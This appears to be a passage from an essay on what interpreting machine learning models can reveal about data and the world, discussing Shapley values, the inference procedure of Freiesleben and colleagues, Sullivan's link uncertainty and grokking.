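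A property that a network represents may be predictive only in combination with others. For example, a network that checks photographs of moles for cancer could subtract the brightness of the lighting from the brightness of the mole to estimate how dark the mole is. Its accuracy would depend on information about the lighting, although the lighting alone doesn't predict cancer.

Establishing that the property is what makes the model accurate also requires care. A common test, which shuffles the property's values among the inputs and measures how far accuracy falls, can mislead. For example, a network might add a meaningless number to its output and then subtract an exact copy of it. The two cancel on every real input, but shuffling only one of them ruins the predictions. Retraining the network without the property is a better test, because the new network can use whatever information remains.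 Even then, a fall in accuracy may mean only that the property made information in the other inputs easier to use.

The conclusion also applies only to the distribution of the held-out data. The photo credit on the horse pictures was predictive in that collection, but not in photographs of horses in general.

#### Properties that a model ignores

A property of the data can be informative even if a model doesn't use it. Suppose x_1 and x_2 are measurements with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the quantity to predict is y = x_1 + x_2. The best prediction from x_1 alone is 1.8x_1, and the best prediction from x_2 alone is 1.8x_2. Each explains 90% of the variance in y. Someone who fully understood the first model would learn nothing from it about x_2, which is just as informative as x_1. Two teams could therefore fully understand two equally accurate models and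 give different accounts of what matters in the data.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that this difference affects even the definition of how much a property matters. The paper studies Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a model's prediction for one input among the input's properties. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. The players join one by one, and each receives the amount their arrival adds to the team's winnings, averaged over all possible joining orders.

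For a model, the players are the properties, and a property joins when its value becomes known. The value of a set S of known properties, v(S), is the model's average output given those values. There are two ways to fill in the unknown properties. Interventional Shapley values draw them without regard to the known ones, which breaks any correlation between the known and unknown properties. Observational Shapley values preserve that correlation by drawing the unknown properties from inputs that match the known values.

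In another example, the same two measurements have normal distributions and the model is f = x_1, which ignores x_2. For an input where both are 1, the model outputs 1. If only x_2 is known, the interventional average is 0, because x_1 is drawn without regard to x_2. The observational average is 0.8, because x_1 tends to be high when x_2 is high.

| Known values | Interventional v | Observational v |
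|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x_1 | 1 | 1 |
| x_2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the observational case, x_1 adds 1 if it joins first and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if it joins second, for an average of 0.6, while x_2 adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, for an average of 0.4. In the interventional case, x_1 gets 1 and x_2 gets 0. Both sets of values are correct, because the model does not use x_2 but x_2 still contains information about the output.

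Chen and colleagues found the same difference with real data. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but it had a nonzero observational value because it correlates with the inputs. Observational values can therefore help detect bias, since a model may depend indirectly on a sensitive property that its developers left out.

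#### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues say that the better kind of Shapley value depends on the purpose. In their first example, a model predicts whether people will repay a loan. They ranked each applicant's properties by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model, setting a property to its average subtracts exactly its interventional value from the output. Interventional values are the right ones here because a rejected applicant wants to know about the bank's model.

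The second example aimed to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a form of linear regression that tends to select a few properties from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. A biologist would want to test all the genes in a correlated group, regardless of which ones a particular model happened to select.

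Changing the model had a similar effect. Elastic Net, another form of linear regression, spreads its weights over correlated properties, and its interventional values also recovered more true genes than the Lasso's. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours. Researchers who want to learn about data can therefore choose both the model and the method of analysing it to suit that purpose.

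Observational values depend on the model as well as the data. For the same input, they are 1.08 for x_1 and 0.72 for x_2 under the model 1.8x_1, and the reverse under the equally accurate model 1.8x_2. They also give credit to properties that only correlate with a cause, so the ranking of genes was a list of candidate causes. Computing interventional values breaks correlations, which can produce impossible inputs, such as a person with a very small waist and an extremely high body mass index. Feature visualisation has the same problem, because it examines a network on images unlike any photograph. The two kinds of Shapley value agree when the properties are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest looking for ways to redescribe the inputs as independent factors.

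### Conditions for learning from a model

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly distinguish auditing a model from using it for scientific inference. An auditor already has facts or standards to check the model against, while a scientist hopes to learn new facts from the model. A scientist should therefore trust a model only after several rounds of auditing.

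If training minimises the squared error, a perfect model outputs the average of the target Y for every input X, written m(X) = E[Y | X]. This average is a fact about the distribution, so Olah's claim is partly true for a perfect model, because anyone who understood m would understand how the average of Y depends on X. But m doesn't show how common each input is, or how widely Y varies around its average. A perfect language model would give the probability of each next word after any beginning, and multiplying these probabilities would give the probability of every possible text. It would therefore be a complete description of the distribution, though not necessarily one that a person could understand.

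Real models only approximate the perfect one, so Freiesleben and colleagues propose a five-step procedure. In their example, models predict the maths grades of students in Portuguese schools on a scale from 0 to 20. A simple linear model predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, plus 0.77 for every point above that average. Both numbers describe something about the students. A neural network that uses all the available information about the students lowers the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its individual weights describes anything about them.

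The first step is to state the question precisely. Here it is how the average maths grade depends on the Portuguese grade P, or E[Y | P]. The second is to check that a perfect model could answer it, given some additional knowledge about the distribution. It could, because

E[Y | P] = E[ m(X) | P ]

For example, if half the students with a 14 in Portuguese have an expected maths grade of 13 and the other half 11, the answer is 12. The third step is to apply the same calculation to the real network, and the fourth is to estimate the result from the available students, since nobody knows the true distribution. Because few students share exactly the same grade, Freiesleben and colleagues added copies of the data with the Portuguese grades changed by up to three points, reasoning that grades vary this much by chance.

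The last step is to estimate the uncertainty from the limited data and from the network itself. Networks with similar accuracy gave different curves, and this was the larger source of uncertainty. The curve was reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but could be far off outside that range, where there were few students. The calculation also assumes that the learning method would be right on average over many training sets, which nobody can test.

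The procedure therefore works only if a perfect model could answer the question, the real model fits well, the inputs used to examine it are realistic, and someone has measured the uncertainty. Even then, the answer is only an association, so the curve does not show whether extra tuition in Portuguese would improve a student's maths.

Images present a further difficulty because a biologist's question might be about the shape of a cell, while the network's inputs are pixels. Freiesleben and colleagues say that translating between the two is notoriously hard. They don't think interpreting single units solves this, and call it a "hopeless enterprise" in ordinary networks. In their view, only the network as a whole represents anything about the world. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) similarly argues that deep networks represent their targets, but that there is no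 good general reason to think particular units or layers represent particular aspects of them. These arguments are weaker against probes and latents, which use directions across many units, than against single units, although the evidence on random seeds and untrained networks suggests caution there too.

### From the distribution to the world

Freiesleben and colleagues define a phenomenon as a real-world process that random variables can describe, so their procedure mostly uses a model to learn about a distribution. Explaining why the distribution is as it is requires more than this procedure. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

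She starts with a well-understood model. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. He placed two types of coin on a board and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. After several rounds the board was segregated, although a coin could stay where it was with only 30% of its neighbours of its own type. The model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did so in any real city. Limited evidence for that came only years later, when researchers studied people's actual preferences.

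Schelling's model clearly shows that understanding a model is not always enough to understand the phenomenon it represents. Schelling did not train the model on data, so Olah's claim doesn't strictly cover it, but it is also possible to understand a trained model without understanding the phenomenon it represents.

Sullivan also argues that people can learn about a phenomenon without understanding much about how the model works. She compares three neural networks that are about equally hard to understand:

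- One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already knew that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its training images mostly showed white skin, which limits the conclusions to those patients.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of disease.
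- The last predicts from dating-site photographs whether someone identifies as gay or straight. With five photographs per person, it had an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both faces and sexual orientation, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

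We learn different amounts about the world from the networks although they are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that the difference comes from evidence outside the model. By this standard, the main weakness of Goodfire's finding about Alzheimer's disease is that blood tubes might explain it, and further study of the network would not rule that out.

#### Is it enough to look outside the model?

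Sullivan compares the details of a network to those of a program that calculates factorials. A climate scientist can use such a program without knowing whether it computes 7! by counting up or down. Other philosophers have objected that this comparison is misleading because, unlike the factorial, the function that a digit classifier should compute has no known short definition. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them.

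A network can make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. To explain a phenomenon and not only predict it, we need to know what the predictions are based on, which is a fact about the network. The discovery that the horse classifier relied on the photo credit was about the classifier, but it also showed that the classifier's success had little to do with horses. Understanding the model was therefore also a way of reducing link uncertainty. Sullivan's view is more plausible for weaker kinds of understanding, such as knowing which things tend to occur together or which hypotheses are worth testing.

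The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Sullivan accepts in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that researchers may need to know which properties a network relies on in order to connect it to the world. She maintains that they need this knowledge only to check the connection.

In that chapter, Sullivan replies to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, who propose that machine learning helps people understand the relationships among the properties represented in the data. On this view, hidden layers are a natural place to look because they show how a network has organised the relevant information. However, they can't be expected to reveal why a property is predictive. Sullivan objects that scientists usually want to know about the world, and that relationships in the data are a means to this end.

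Tamir and Shech also distinguish a lack of evidence for a connection from data that represent the wrong thing. Sullivan illustrates the second problem with a network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because the hospitals' existing treatment plans kept their death rate low. The network had correctly learned a real association. But the researchers also wanted help in planning treatment, and a doctor who acted on this rating would have withdrawn the care that protected these patients.

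In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) thinks Sullivan has misidentified the obstacle. A trained model has an empirical basis from the start because it comes from data, whereas Schelling's model came from a guess about people's preferences. Jensen says the usual obstacle is mechanism uncertainty, which means not knowing the causal mechanism behind the associations the model has learned. She compares trained models to phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without explaining why. For example, a tide table based on past observations can be accurate even if its makers know nothing about the moon's gravity. *Machine learning and theory ladenness* (2026) draws the same comparison and argues that people can build such models with hardly any theory of the subject.

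Jensen's account fits the pneumonia network better than the dating-site network. For the pneumonia network, the association between asthma and survival was well supported and only its cause was unclear. But the photographs people choose for a dating site may not represent their faces in general. Researchers can face an unclear cause, unrepresentative data, or both, and understanding the network better doesn't solve either problem by itself.

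### Does knowing the data explain the model?

Olah also makes a claim in the other direction at the start of his essay, that understanding a network is "fundamentally tied" to understanding its data. The data can explain much about a model, such as why word vectors arrange the months in a circle. But many models can fit the same data. If the training examples are 0 → 0 and 2 → 4, a model could double the input, square it or store both examples. Given the input 3, the first model would output 6, the second would output 9, and the third would have no output.

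A single network can change its method while its data stay the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network appears for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly improves on examples it has not seen. The network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens. Someone who knew only the training data could not tell whether the network was still memorising or had found a general rule. The choice of unit also matters, because tanh and ReLU networks arrange the same inputs differently.

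Adding the rest of the recipe removes this ambiguity, because the data, architecture, learning rule and random starting weights together determine the trained network, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the recipe, without the data, is the part people can understand, and that it is more useful than the finished weights for building or changing a network. They point out that nobody can pass on the data in the same way, because someone who heard every image and its label described would still not grasp the whole collection.

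Knowing how a network is trained, and on what data, is also different from knowing what the training will produce. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and all the training examples. Neuroscientists would welcome this much information about a brain, but researchers who have it for a network still need to decide what would count as understanding the network and which of the measurements they would need.
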